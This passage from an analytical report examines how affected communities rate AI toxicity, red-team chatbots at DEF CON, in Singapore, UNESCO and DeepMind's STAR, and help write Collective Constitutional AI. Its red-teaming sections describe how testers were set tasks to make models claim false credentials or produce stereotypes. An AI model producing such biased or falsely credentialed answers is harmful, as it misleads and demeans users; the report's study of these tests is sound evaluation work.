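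The wording of the question may have contributed. An Asian rater who judges whether a post would be toxic to Asian people can consult her own reaction, but an out-group rater has to guess at someone else's and may guess too high. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 people rate AI-generated images for how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Raters consistently expected more harm to others than to themselves, though the gap varied between demographic groups. This tendency could explain the harsher out-group ratings in ModelCitizens, but not the opposite result for posts about Asian people.

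Chance also accounts for part of the 27.5%. Suppose 30% of people, both inside and outside a group, would call a certain post toxic. A panel of three will call it toxic by majority about 22% of the time, so two panels, one from each side, will reach different verdicts about 34% of the time even though the two populations don't differ. On a post that only 10% of people would call toxic, the panels will still differ about 5% of the time. The same problem affects the one comment in eight on which Goyal and colleagues' pools differed by a full point. To find out how much disagreement group membership adds, researchers could split the in-group raters into two random panels and see how often those disagree. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between the two sides' scores, so chance isn't the whole explanation. Prolific members' unverified claims about their identity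 could have made the real differences look smaller.

The researchers next trained three versions of a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to detect toxic posts, each with a different set of labels. They tested each version on 669 new posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on the test posts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Both groups, by majority | 74.9% |
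| In-group | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that in-group labels may be a more reliable guide to toxicity, but the differences are small. In-group labels outperformed the pooled labels by two posts out of 669 and the out-group labels by 19. Training on out-group labels alone produced almost three quarters of the total improvement.

A more basic difficulty is that the test's answer key consisted of in-group labels. A model trained on one group's labels will tend to be better at predicting more labels from the same kind of people. If the researchers had used out-group labels as the key, the model trained on out-group labels might well have scored higher. The experiment shows that a developer who wants to match the judgment of targeted groups should train on their labels, but it can't show that their judgment is more accurate, because scoring against in-group labels assumes that it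 is.

The model trained on in-group labels also did better than the original model on three outside datasets, including one based on Facebook's moderation rules. These tests avoid the circular answer key, but they compare training on in-group labels with no extra training, so they don't show whether out-group labels would have helped as much.

### Disabled people and ableist language

Two studies asked disabled people and language models to judge ableist language, which treats disabled people as lesser. It often takes the form of praise or pity, which automatic filters can easily miss.

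In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others, mostly from social media. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. The ableist comments received an average toxicity score of 2.46 from three commercial toxicity filters and 7.07 from disabled people.

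Some of that gap comes from how Phutane and colleagues built the dataset. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called something out as offensive or ableist, so a high rating from other disabled people was likely. A filter's score also may not mean the same thing as a person's rating of 7 out of 10. The finding is still bad news for anyone who relies on such filters to protect disabled users. But filters differ from human raters in many ways, so a gap between the two can't show how much of a disabled person's judgment comes from being disabled. Measuring that requires a comparison with non-disabled people.

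GPT-4, Claude and Gemini gave lower toxicity scores than disabled people did, but GPT-4, Claude and Llama overrated ableism, especially in comments that weren't ableist. Making the models more sensitive therefore wouldn't fix both problems. Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. They appreciated that the models recognised common forms of ableism, but found many explanations generic, clinical or judgmental.

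Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, reported a result more favourable to AI. They had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters, and 110 people with the corresponding disabilities marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers combined these responses into one set of notes per story. GPT-4o then wrote its own notes on the same stories. Just over 100 other disabled people judged both sets, believing at first that AI had written both.

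Participants agreed with the AI's notes and the human notes equally often, 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes, 23.4% preferred the human notes and 32.7% had no preference. Participants liked the AI's plain language and consistency. They thought the human notes drew more on experience but were wordier, with corrections that didn't always fit the explanations.

The preference for the AI notes may have more to do with editing than with insight into ableism. For the human notes, Smith and colleagues included any phrase that at least two participants had marked for a similar reason, then merged several people's explanations into one, using GPT-4o for first drafts. Notes combined this way are likely to read worse than a single author's. The human notes scored slightly higher for spotting ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, while the AI notes scored higher for corrections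 in six of the seven.

When the first group worked alone, its members often disagreed about which sentences were ableist, but the judges accepted most of what they read in either set of notes. It is easier to accept a plausible objection than to think of it, so agreement with finished notes is a weak test of whoever wrote them. Some judges also changed their minds. An autistic participant saw nothing ableist in a story until reading the notes, and another participant admitted to still holding many negative ideas about disability. Reading the notes could have helped these people overcome the kind of adaptation that worried Elster and Nussbaum, or merely persuaded them to complain. Smith and colleagues' design can't show which happened. It also included no non-disabled judges, so it can't show whether disability made any difference.

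### AXLE

In most comparisons, researchers record whether a rater has relevant experience and assume she uses it. Munir and colleagues tested this assumption with AXLE, a short guided conversation held before rating begins.

They wrote 30 posts, ten each about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. Each post had to pass for an ordinary opinion, contain no slurs and echo arguments common in hostile communities. A person with experience of the targeted group also had to be plausibly likely to understand it differently from other readers. One post says there is nothing wrong with wanting your home town to stay recognisable. Some readers will think of shops closing on the high street, while others will remember neighbours who wanted them to leave.

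Half of the 104 raters were selected for lived experience of the topic. In each half, 30 people talked with a chatbot and 22 didn't. Those in the chatbot group first read about a local dispute, such as a heated town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. The chatbot then asked them about their own lives, basing each question on their last answer and steering towards subjects such as class, language, race or disability without naming them. A language model turned the answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which the rater could reread while working.

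Every rater judged ten posts on one subject from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). They wrote at least 50 words of reasons for each and scored how relevant their identity or experience felt, also from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Raters | Felt relevance | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lived experience, conversation | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| Lived experience, no conversation | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| No lived experience, conversation | 3.19 | 3.08 |
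| No lived experience, no conversation | 2.68 | 2.68 |

People selected for lived experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did (3.38 against 2.97, p = .026), but their harm ratings weren't detectably different (p = .61). The conversation raised harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029) and the share of "clearly harmful" verdicts from 9.5% to 17.3%.

Lived experience may still affect harm ratings. When the table's rows are combined, people selected for lived experience gave an average rating of 3.04 and the rest gave 2.91, a gap of 0.13 points. The conversation's effect was 0.34 points and only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so a study of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.13 points. Prolific's filters also mistakenly put some people with lived experience in the comparison group, which would have narrowed the gap.

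The conversation increased disagreement. Alpha was lower, as already mentioned (0.066 against 0.111), and the answers to each post were more evenly spread over the five labels. Munir and colleagues measured this spread in bits, where 0 means that everyone chose the same label and 2.32 means that all five were equally common. The spread rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. For posts purely about gender, the average harm rating barely changed, but the spread grew more than for any other type of post, because some raters became harsher and others more lenient.

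The overall fall in agreement came from the posts on religion and on gender and sexuality, each rated by only 12 people with the conversation and 12 without. Among the 56 people who rated posts about immigration, alpha was slightly higher with the conversation (0.096) than without it (0.082). The immigration posts also served as a pilot for the method.

Munir and colleagues examined 240 of the written reasons, from 24 raters, which offer some clues to what the conversation did. Among people selected for having no lived experience of the topic, the share of reasons that drew on some kind of lived experience rose from 10% without the conversation to 48% with it. Often the filter hadn't tested for that experience. Some people who rated posts about gender, for example, wrote about class or the region where they grew up. A comparison group of "unaffected" people may therefore have plenty of relevant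 experience, which makes it harder to find a difference between the groups. Experience also didn't always lead to harsher ratings. Some raters cited their own unfamiliarity with a hostile argument as a reason for a more innocent reading.

Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary. The effects would probably be smaller on posts less likely to divide readers. For religion and for gender and sexuality, each of the four cells contained only six people.

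After a chatbot had asked about their background for five turns, raters may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such a guess should have pushed raters towards the same answer, whereas their answers spread out. That would follow only if every rater acted on the guess. Suppose ten raters would all have given a post a 2, and five of them raise it to 4 to please the researchers. The average rises to 3 and agreement falls, as it did in the study. The control group had no conversation, so a better test would give it one of the same length about something irrelevant, such as cooking.

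The accounts that the language model wrote may also influence raters' judgments. The researchers checked 12 of them against the conversations and found that five contained at least one detail the conversation didn't support. A rater who rereads such an account may be responding partly to the model's version of her life.

### Why a difference does not show greater accuracy

If former parolees rate a chatbot's answer as more harmful than crowdworkers do, they may have spotted a real danger or they may be too quick to see one. The ratings would be the same in both cases. Treating one group's ratings as the correct answers, as ModelCitizens does, assumes that this group is right.

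The assumption is easiest to defend when the question is how members of a group feel. Even then, each rater knows only her own feelings for certain and has to guess at other people's. In ModelCitizens, agreement between raters (alpha) ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight groups of posts, so one rater's opinion was a poor guide to another's. Researchers could recruit 200 Muslim raters, use the ratings of 100 as the answer key, and test whether the other 100 predict those ratings better than non-Muslims do. If they do, affected raters know better how their group will react, and a developer could use the size of that advantage to decide how many of them to hire.

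Coded terms allow a stricter test, because their meaning doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Some neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler", since H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Researchers could collect 50 posts that use "88" and similar codes in their hateful sense, and 50 in which the same characters are innocent, such as a bus number or a year of birth. Suppose general raters flag 20 of the hateful posts and 10 of the innocent ones. If affected raters flag 40 and 10, they are better at telling the two apart. If they flag 40 and 30, they have caught 20 more hateful posts but also flagged 20 more innocent ones, so they may only be more inclined to flag posts. A developer might still want such raters for an early search, but not to decide whose account to suspend.

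For the parole chatbot, the best evidence would come from harm that happens later. Former parolees, parole lawyers and crowdworkers could each read descriptions of men who confided in a therapist employed by the parole department, and predict which of them were sent back to prison as a result. Researchers would then compare the predictions with the records. They should use past cases, because it would be wrong to give out advice they suspect is dangerous just to see what happens, and they should leave out any case a rater might recognise. The test would cover only harms that leave a record, so it might miss a man who stops trusting therapists and starts drinking again.

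### Giving general raters background information

If affected raters do better because they know what certain words mean, a developer could explain those words to the other raters. Researchers tried this with hate speech by adding explanations of specialised terms to the posts. The explanations raised agreement between members and non-members of the targeted groups by up to 11.3% on average, and brought non-members' labels closer to those of members.

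This applies the briefing test from the discussion of the knowledge reason to vocabulary. The result suggests that some of the knowledge that gives the in-group its advantage can be written down. Greater agreement is a promising sign for coded terms, since a rater who doesn't know what a term means can only guess, though it isn't the same as greater accuracy. But a glossary can't explain why an ordinary sentence about a home town might frighten someone. Slang also changes, so the developer would still need people who know it to keep the glossary up to date.

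More context doesn't always reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues added an invented conversation around their posts, in-group and out-group raters disagreed less about posts targeting Asian and Black people but more about posts targeting the other six groups. Out-group raters more often missed harm that in-group raters saw. The added comments could have given in-group raters new details to recognise while reassuring out-group raters. GPT-4o wrote the comments, so real conversations might have a different effect.

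AXLE prompts general raters to think about their own lives and gives them no facts about the targeted group. In Munir and colleagues' study, people without the relevant experience who had the conversation gave higher harm ratings (3.08) than people with the experience who didn't have it (2.88). But two groups can have the same average while objecting to different posts, and a rater thinking about growing up poor won't necessarily notice what a migrant would. A developer would have to compare the groups post by post to find out whether a conversation can replace recruitment.

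### Simulated group members

A cheaper idea is to have a language model play a group member. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested this on 1,200 posts about women and about Black, Mexican, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQ people. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was, for example, a Muslim data annotator, and had it look for hate speech. They repeated the task with an out-group identity, in this case Catholic, and with no identity. Their main measure was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses hate speech or raises false alarms.

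The model scored higher in the in-group role than in the out-group role for all six groups, although the scores for posts about Jewish people were nearly equal (0.631 and 0.627). For every group, it scored even higher with no role.

| Posts about | In-group role | Out-group role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Mexican people | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| Muslim people | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
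| Jewish people | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| Women | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

Gajewska and colleagues write that the model without a role typically came between the other two, which doesn't match these figures. The model usually missed more hate speech when it was given a role. Playing a Mexican annotator, it missed 70% of the hateful posts about Mexicans, compared with 62% without a role.

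They also tried more detailed characters. For each post, the system searched Wikipedia for background and invented a person with a matching history and beliefs. With these characters, the in-group version of Gemini beat the original model with no role for four of the six groups. The gain may come more from the background information than from convincing imitation, though, since some out-group characters improved as well. For posts about Black people, the white character's score rose from 0.755 to 0.857, higher than the Black character's 0.809.

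The answer key is also a problem here because it came from MTurk crowdworkers, not from members of the targeted groups. A perfect imitation of a Muslim rater could have scored badly whenever Muslims and crowdworkers disagreed, so the study can't show how well the model imitated anyone. Munir and colleagues cite earlier work in which models playing demographic roles reproduced only a small part of the variation among real raters. Newer models might do better. Developers can also train a model on a group's actual ratings, which provide far more information than the group's name.

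Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not need to be told to play an affected person. GPT-4o had no instruction to pretend to be disabled, and disabled judges agreed with its notes as often as with those of other disabled people. It could plausibly do a first check of drafts for ableist phrases, since a writer can ignore a bad suggestion. The results are weaker support for replacing affected raters in a study of harm, because people can agree with every objection on a list without noticing that the most important one is missing. Before relying on a simulated former parolee, a developer should compare its ratings with those of real former parolees on answers the model has never seen, which would still require recruiting some of them.

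## Asking affected communities to look for failures

A rater judges answers that the developer has chosen. If none of them concerns therapists who work for the parole department, a former parolee may never have reason to mention the danger he knows best. In red-teaming, he can ask about it himself, so his experience affects which conversations take place as well as how he judges them.

Being outnumbered also matters less in a search for failures than in a vote. Six crowdworkers can outvote three former parolees, but if one of the nine saves a conversation in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer can read it, check the facts and try to reproduce it, whatever the other eight found. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations about parole a year and gives that advice in one of every 50. Then 200 people will receive it, although 98% of testers who ask once will see nothing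 wrong. A single transcript can't show how common a failure is, so the developer still has to repeat the question many times.

These advantages depend on how much freedom the organisers give the testers, and several well-known exercises gave them little.

### The DEF CON events

In August 2023, at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the organisers as the convention's AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of Humane Intelligence, said in TRT World before the event that it needed people with a wide range of "lived experiences", expertise and backgrounds.

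She was asking for diverse testers, not specifically affected ones. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that about 2,500 people queued before the doors opened and that SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes for 21 set tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task if they tried them all. One task was to make a model claim a qualification it didn't have, such as a therapist's licence. A former parolee could have completed it without asking about therapists who report to parole agents.

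Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives the shares that the organisers judged successful: 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Spotting an arithmetic error doesn't require lived experience, and these figures don't show how often the models fail, because contestants chose which attempts to submit.

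Chowdhury had promised a "direct pipeline" of feedback to the companies. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the results went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. This does not show that any developer acted on them.

The organisers of the 2024 event included a process for responding to reported flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of the model's safety programme decided whether to change its documentation, and paid hackers who showed that the public needed to know more about its purpose, abilities or dangers. These testers were also convention-goers, not people chosen for being affected. Changing the documentation is also a limited remedy, because the institute could add a warning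 that OLMo gives unreliable advice about parole, but someone who never read it would still get the same advice.

### From recruitment to report in Singapore

In late 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence to test models for cultural stereotypes in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes each stage.

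IMDA first recruited testers through a partner institute in each country, looking for experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Fifty-four took part in person. Japan's six came from two universities, a national research centre, the country's AI Safety Institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024). IMDA writes that the testers drew on their lived experience as well as their expertise, but it selected them for their expertise. An Indian sociologist could therefore be selected for knowing about caste stereotypes without belonging to a caste that suffers from them.

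The experts then helped decide what to test by collecting examples of stereotypes in two online workshops and voting on the categories that most concerned them in their own countries. The Indian team added caste, which is missing from the American bias test that IMDA had used as a starting point. The Vietnamese team described a bias against younger people, whereas Western discussions of age bias usually concern older people.

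The vote also kept disability and sexual orientation from becoming named categories in the challenge. Both were on IMDA's original list, but neither reached the top three in any country, so testers could raise them only under an open heading. Disabled or gay people from the same countries might well have ranked the list differently.

In the challenge, each team tested three of four code-named models, once in English and once in a regional language. IMDA told the teams to imitate ordinary users and gave the most points for getting a biased answer with a single message. In one conversation, a model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners with names from three ethnic groups, and matched each man's offence to a local stereotype about his group. A tester from Singapore recognised the pattern, which an outsider unfamiliar with the names might have missed.

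Testers flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 (60%) of them. They accepted 67% of the flags in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills may have affected the result. The gap could also come from the graders, because staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country's own annotator scored the answers in its language. The models may have behaved worse in Thai or Malay, but staff in Singapore may also have missed stereotypes about other countries, or national annotators may have been more generous to their own teams.

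Some of the accepted failures may not have been bias. Testers sometimes forced a model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects the model may have picked whichever was named first. Asking again with the order reversed would have shown whether it did.

Another 308 people from seven countries took part online that December. Annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 flags, almost the same proportion as before.

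In its February 2025 report, IMDA advised developers to test in more languages and hire people with cultural knowledge, and it planned to turn the results into automated tests. Its next steps did not include repairs by any of the four developers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. That round tested AI applications for data leaks, so it can't show whether the stereotypes remain.

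### UNESCO's exercise on abuse of women

UNESCO and Humane Intelligence also ran an exercise on how chatbots might stereotype women or help people abuse them. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for other organisations based on that exercise. It recommends including the people a technology affects most, because they are often best placed to identify its harms. Yet the testers in UNESCO's exercise were senior diplomats and UNESCO staff. Some may have suffered online abuse, but the guide doesn't describe that as a condition of taking part or give the number of participants.

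UNESCO had already reached affected people through an earlier survey of 901 women journalists in 125 countries, 73% of whom said they had experienced online violence. In one of the guide's two examples, a model wrote insults about a woman journalist that a harasser could have reused in several languages. A journalist who had lived through a harassment campaign could have told the developer which parts of it did the most damage and whether a chatbot would have made it worse.

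In the other example, a model assessed two mathematics pupils with the same record. It wrote that David had the potential to excel, but that Chineme's progress depended on opportunities to build her confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues present this as a possible gender bias. However, Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the model may have responded to her apparent origin, and it might have written something different if asked again. Testers would have to use names from one country and repeat the request many times to isolate the effect of gender. The guide warns against condemning a whole system because of one biased answer.

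Chowdhury and colleagues recommend giving testers prepared questions with blanks to fill in. This helps people who have never used a chatbot, but it means that the organisers, rather than the testers, choose what to ask. Affected testers could practise with the prepared questions and then spend most of the session asking their own.

The guide also recommends that organisers check, perhaps after six months or a year, whether developers have acted on the findings. It reports no such check for UNESCO's exercise. Humane Intelligence kept the model anonymous, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

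### Matching testers and raters in STAR

These events had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether affected people find more failures than others do. Google DeepMind researchers made that comparison in January 2024 in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), using membership of a racial or gender group to decide who was affected. They collected 8,360 conversations between a chatbot and 225 testers, all living in the United States.

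For each conversation, the researchers' system generated instructions that told the tester which rule to try to make the chatbot break. They also set how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, but the tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers assigned half of the attempts that targeted each group to its own members and half to outsiders.

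Two other people then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their ratings. These raters normally belonged to the target group, but medical professionals rated conversations on medical topics and fact-checkers rated those on matters of public debate. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person, matched in the same way, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues call this step arbitration and kept all three ratings. To measure the effect of matching raters, they also had outsiders rate some of the conversations about particular groups.

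| What the researchers measured | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who said the chatbot broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Raters who said it broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attempts in which testers got it to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attempts in which testers got it to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Matching made a clear difference to ratings only for hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues report that in-group raters saw a violation in 45% of cases for the two rules combined. They put the out-group rate at 30% in their text, but at 38% or 39% in their tables. Even the table figures are hard to explain, because out-group raters saw violations in about 41% of cases for each rule separately, and the combined rate should fall between those two rates. The real gap between in-group and out-group raters is therefore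 probably closer to 5 percentage points than 15.

In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Out-group raters were also more likely to judge a response acceptable because it included a disclaimer. Neither this study nor ModelCitizens, where out-group raters were usually harsher, had an independent answer key for checking which group was right.

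Matching testers to the group they targeted had no statistically significant effect on whether they succeeded. This counts against the idea that members of a group are generally better at provoking failures that harm it, but it is a weak test of whether they think of better questions, because the instructions had already told everyone which group to target and which rule to break. Success rates also ignore variety. Suppose crowdworkers produce 30 failures in 100 conversations, nearly all of them the same familiar insult, while former parolees produce 20 failures in 100 conversations, of twelve different kinds. The developer learns more from the former parolees despite their lower success rate.

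A better test would let both groups choose their own questions. Judges who didn't know which group found each failure would then count the distinct failures and mark those the developer already knew about.

The fixed instructions did spread attempts across groups, which let the researchers see that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that didn't appear when they looked at race and gender separately. Testers choosing for themselves might have made too few attempts on some groups to reveal this. Matching limited the coverage, however, because the researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

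Arbitration is useful because it shows why people disagree. Some of STAR's raters disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes "promotes" them, a fault in the rule's wording that the developer can fix. On the parole answer, one rater might write that therapy is confidential and another that this therapist works for the parole department. An arbitrator who read both explanations would know which fact to check. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both sides carefully, but they didn't test whether arbitration gives better verdicts than a majority vote among three people who never see each other's reasons.

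### Publicity and repairs

Critics suspect that companies join public exercises mainly to look responsible. Feffer and others, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, ask in a paper's title whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". At a 2026 panel discussion described in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council called evaluations that nobody has validated or audited "just a marketing stunt". He meant AI evaluations in general, but the charge could apply to community events too. A company can lend its model for a weekend and gain a reputation for openness without fixing anything. If the testers come from an affected community, it can also claim to have consulted them.

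The 2023 event is easy to criticise in this way. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the 2023 event to a high-profile partnership with the White House and calls the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural".

Chowdhury and colleagues reply that companies otherwise test their models in private, setting the standard and deciding whether they have met it. Outside exercises give policymakers evidence that doesn't come from the companies. According to Michigan Public (2023), the DEF CON organisers also wanted to hear from people who may use AI very differently from specialists.

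Publicity can also get flaws fixed, so press coverage is not a sign that an exercise was useless. Before the 2023 event, Chowdhury said that people who found a flaw would post it on Twitter, and it might get fixed if it was bad enough or the person complaining was influential. A man just out of prison has few followers, but an event that attracts reporters may give him some influence.

To find out whether an exercise did more than attract attention, organisers would need to publish when the developer received each confirmed failure, what the developer changed, and whether the failure returned when someone reworded the question, since a patch might fix only the original wording. They would also need a comparison, because developers often replace their models and some failures disappear without being reported. Suppose organisers confirm 200 minor failures, report a random 100 to the developer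 and hold back the rest for six months. If 60 of the reported failures and 35 of the others have disappeared by then, reporting probably accounts for about 25 repairs. Organisers should report any dangerous failure immediately and leave it out of the experiment.

The developer could also give a third party a sealed list of known failures before the event. If everything the testers found was already on the list, the developer learned little from the exercise, although the exercise may still have pushed it to act.

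### Open reporting instead of appointed panels

At the same Harvard discussion, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued against leaving evaluation to selected panels or experts. He said that if only 20 organisations were allowed to evaluate models, society would probably lose interesting insights, because "we don't know what we don't know". He wants the public to be able to report faults. To encourage companies to respond, governments might protect them from liability if they fix a reported problem within 60 days.

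His argument also applies to panels of affected people. If a charity appoints twelve former parolees, they may all know about therapists employed by the parole department, but none may have worn an ankle monitor or been on parole in a rural county. An open channel would let someone with either experience report a failure that the panel hadn't thought to look for.

Public reporting relies on people realising that an answer harmed them. A man who follows a chatbot's advice and goes back to prison may never connect the two, and if he does, he may no longer have access to the conversation. A recruited panel can look for dangerous advice before anyone follows it. Public reporting also needs people to check the reports. In Singapore, annotators rejected about four in ten flags even though the testers were trained experts.

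Ghosh's liability proposal would give companies a reason to answer reports, which none of the public exercises could guarantee. Much would depend on who decides whether a problem is fixed. If the company decides, it could change one sentence about therapists and claim protection while the chatbot still sends worried men to their parole agents. Former parolees could test the repair with new questions before the protection takes effect. The government would also have to decide whether a quick repair cancels the claims of people the advice had already harmed.

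## Asking affected communities to write the rules

A former parolee who red-teams a chatbot can show that it tells frightened men on parole to contact their parole agents, but somebody else decides what it should do instead. Helping to write the chatbot's constitution would give him a part in that decision. Most of the larger projects that let outsiders shape the rules have recruited a cross-section of the public, in which former parolees are a tiny minority. A few smaller projects have recruited from particular communities.

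### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and CIP ran what they believe was one of the first experiments in which members of the public directed a language model's behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt et al., 2024) describes the experiment. The organisers considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI, but settled on 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's records didn't let them match race. Because participants in a trial run had submitted nonsense, the organisers also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, a requirement that would probably have excluded someone just out of prison.

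Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Each participant normally had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, and could choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which is closer to the number of votes per submitted statement.)

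CIP then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. According to Anthropic's account, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, one of the rejected statements would have restricted AI for people with criminal records. Anthropic lists its removal among the judgment calls that reasonable people could dispute. Former prisoners would probably welcome the decision, but a moderator made it rather than the voters.

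Software then placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and found two clusters. The organisers kept the statements that had the most support in both clusters, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

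### Group-aware consensus

To decide which statements did best in both clusters, the organisers used *group-aware consensus*. With two clusters, A and B, a statement's score is

probability that a member of A agrees × probability that a member of B agrees

If 90% of one cluster and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If 98% and 70% agree, it scores 0.686. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement gets into the constitution and the second doesn't, even though large majorities in both clusters support it. Very high agreement in one cluster can't make up for much lower agreement in the other, so the method protects a large minority from being outvoted.

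Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, which was 95. They admitted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The cut-off is harder to reach when there are more clusters. A statement with 90% support in every cluster scores 0.81 with two clusters but 0.66 with four.

An affected group gets this protection only if it forms a cluster, and a small group rarely will. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members among the 1,002 participants. The clusters come from votes on every kind of statement, and former parolees probably vote much like other people on whether AI should be honest or polite. Suppose all 20 are in a cluster of 500 and oppose a principle that 90% of everyone else supports. Agreement in their cluster falls from 90% to 86.4%, and the principle still passes with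 a score of 0.78.

Getting a principle adopted would be harder still. If a former parolee had proposed that the AI warn people about therapists who work for parole departments, most voters wouldn't have known whether this was sensible. The score counts only agreement, so a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree" does. If 70% of each cluster agreed, 28% passed and 2% disagreed, the score would be 0.49, and the proposal would fail because voters lacked knowledge that former parolees could have supplied.

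The organisers could have treated former parolees as a cluster of their own, regardless of how they voted. That would have required asking about criminal records, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes even by ordinary demographic groups, because they were worried about privacy and didn't want to claim to speak for anyone. There would also have been too few votes. The 38,252 votes averaged about 139 for each of the 275 statements, and a 2% group would cast about three of those. The organisers would have had to recruit many more former parolees or give their votes more weight.

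The 21 starting statements included "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and another about rectifying historical injustices. Neither is among the 75 principles. The paper's appendix doesn't include them in its examples of rejected statements, but the organisers admitted statements in order of score, so both probably fell below the cut-off. Participants did support the AI treating everyone equally well and being accessible to people with disabilities. They may have been willing to meet a particular need but unwilling to put some communities ahead of others. Many voters also know disability from their own families, which isn't true of parole.

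### Training a model on the public's rules

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own, and kept everything else the same. It then tested both on knowledge and mathematics, and paid raters to talk to two models at once and choose between the answers. It converted the raters' choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, with an existing Anthropic model set at 0.

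| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Labelled "harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The paper labels the score in the last row inconsistently. The table calls it harmfulness, which would make the public's model safer. The text calls the same numbers harmlessness, which would make that model less safe, and then concludes that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". The text also calls the difference only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's 2023 account reports no significant difference. Whichever label is right, the gap is small. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point difference means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

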